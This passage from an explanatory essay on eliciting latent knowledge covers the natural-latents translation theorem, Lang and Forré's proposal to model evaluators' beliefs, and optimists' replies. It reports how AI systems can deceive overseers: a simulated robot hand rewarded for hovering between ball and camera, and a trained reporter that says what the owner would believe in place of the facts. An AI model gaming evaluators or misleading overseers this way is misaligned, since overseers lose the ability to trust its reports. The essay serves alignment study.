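| The result of the 17th flip | No | No |

Suppose that Bob thinks in terms of the bias and Alice in terms of which side came up more often in the first batch. Bob's concept meets the mediation condition exactly, so the only error comes from redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. After seeing the second batch, a person is still uncertain about Alice's answer by 0.058 bits on average. Their theorem allows for such errors and puts a limit on the uncertainty that remains when Bob translates:

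uncertainty about Alice's answer, given the bias ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Before anyone flips the coin, the uncertainty is a full bit, so knowing the bias gives Bob at least 88% of the information he needs. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of cases. Bob can only guess when the bias is exactly one half, but when it is 0.6, the chance of more tails than heads in 1,000 flips is less than one in a billion.

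The translation doesn't work in the other direction. Bob can't tell from "mostly heads" whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9, because Alice's concept fails the mediation condition. If both used natural latents for the same two batches, each could translate the other's.

### Concepts that may fail the conditions

Some of the concepts that matter most to an overseer seem to fail the redundancy condition. One example is "nobody ever logged in to this account", where *X*₁ is the login records from more than a year ago and *X*₂ is the records since. A single login two years ago appears only in *X*₁, so an overseer can't tell from *X*₂ alone whether the account was ever used. "Somebody uses this account every day" comes much closer to meeting the condition, because either set of records would normally reveal it. Other concepts that depend on a single event have the same problem as the first example,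 such as whether anyone ever copied a file or whether a user ever gave permission.

Similarly, if the vault has an accurate camera on each side of the pedestal, either picture shows whether the diamond is there, unless a thief can leave a perfect fake. In that case, which is the one that worries the owner, the statement "The real diamond is on the pedestal" fails the redundancy condition for these two pictures. It might meet the condition for other parts of the world, such as two samples from the stone itself, but only if she can examine them.

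The theorem also assumes that both parties make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, but people would want a vault AI because it predicts better than they do. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two parties would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Training could also produce a human simulator, which would not use the translation.

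### Modelling what the overseer believes

A model of what people would believe is dangerous when it is mistaken for a report of the facts, but it could be useful to a developer who knows what it is. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes using such a model to interpret people's ratings. The paper starts from a well-known failure in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera. Evaluators rewarded it because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew what they believed could treat their approval as a reward for grasping, not for hovering.

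Lang and Forré describe an outcome by its features, meaning the things about it that the evaluator cares about. Let λ be the list of features that an outcome really has, ε the list that the evaluator believes it has, and *R* the value she places on each. Then:

true value = λ · *R*, while her rating = ε · *R*

The dot means the same as in the AlphaZero formula. Suppose the administrator cares about two features of a clean-up, the number of people it locks out and the number of licences it frees. She rates two clean-ups that had identical results.

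| Clean-up | What happened (lock-outs, licences) | What she believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Second | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −9 |

Her two ratings of the same outcome look contradictory if the developer assumes that she noticed everything. But a developer who knows her beliefs can infer from the first row that a licence is worth 1 to her and from the second that a lock-out is worth −10, so the mistaken rating does no harm.

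With the first row alone, the developer would learn nothing about lock-outs, and her rating would fit even a system that valued them. Lang and Forré make the same point about code with a security flaw that the evaluator doesn't notice. They call a belief model complete if ratings leave no such ambiguity. A model is complete whenever every combination of features that can really occur can be produced by adding and subtracting the combinations the evaluator believes she has seen.

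This requires the developer to know which features the evaluator cares about, what she believes about each thing she sees, and which features each outcome really has. Finding out the last of these is close to what the direct translator is meant to do, so the proposal depends on at least a partial solution to the vault problem.

Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They show that a richer model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one can. One way to meet the second condition is to find features that translate into the evaluator's by multiplication and addition alone, both for what happened and what she believes. They suggest looking for these features inside large general-purpose AI models, because researchers have had some success extracting recognisable concepts from activations in this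 way. They call the proposal preliminary and present no experiments.

### Replies from optimists

Christiano and colleagues report that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to hold one of two views. Some expect the problem to be easy. They reason that a predictor already has to represent what is happening, so a reporter may most naturally answer questions by translating that representation, and honesty on easy questions would then carry over to hard ones. Others expect the problem to become serious only for AI systems far more capable than people. They hope to find a solution before then with the help of weaker systems, which debate and similar methods can keep in check.

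Optimists can also question the premises. *core assumptions of elk* lists two: that the predictor's ontology may be arbitrarily alien, and that the predictor nevertheless "knows" whether the diamond is in the vault. The case for the first is weaker than the thought experiment suggests. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. They add that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise, and that researchers can often combine parts of different networks successfully. They conclude that minds and models largely share concepts by default.

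This is good evidence that a capable AI will have something close to our concept of a diamond. It is weaker evidence about concepts such as "unused", on which two competent administrators might disagree. It also addresses only the ontology problem. An AI with exactly our concept of a diamond could still learn to say what the owner would believe, if its training rewards that. Language models may be especially prone to this because they learn what people would say from a large amount of human writing. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought it could become increasingly unclear whether such models use words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a person would say.

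The breaker can win the game without showing that the bad reporter is likely. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to suggest solutions, says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano and colleagues study the worst case anyway, because a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, when there may be little time to find another. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case is possible.
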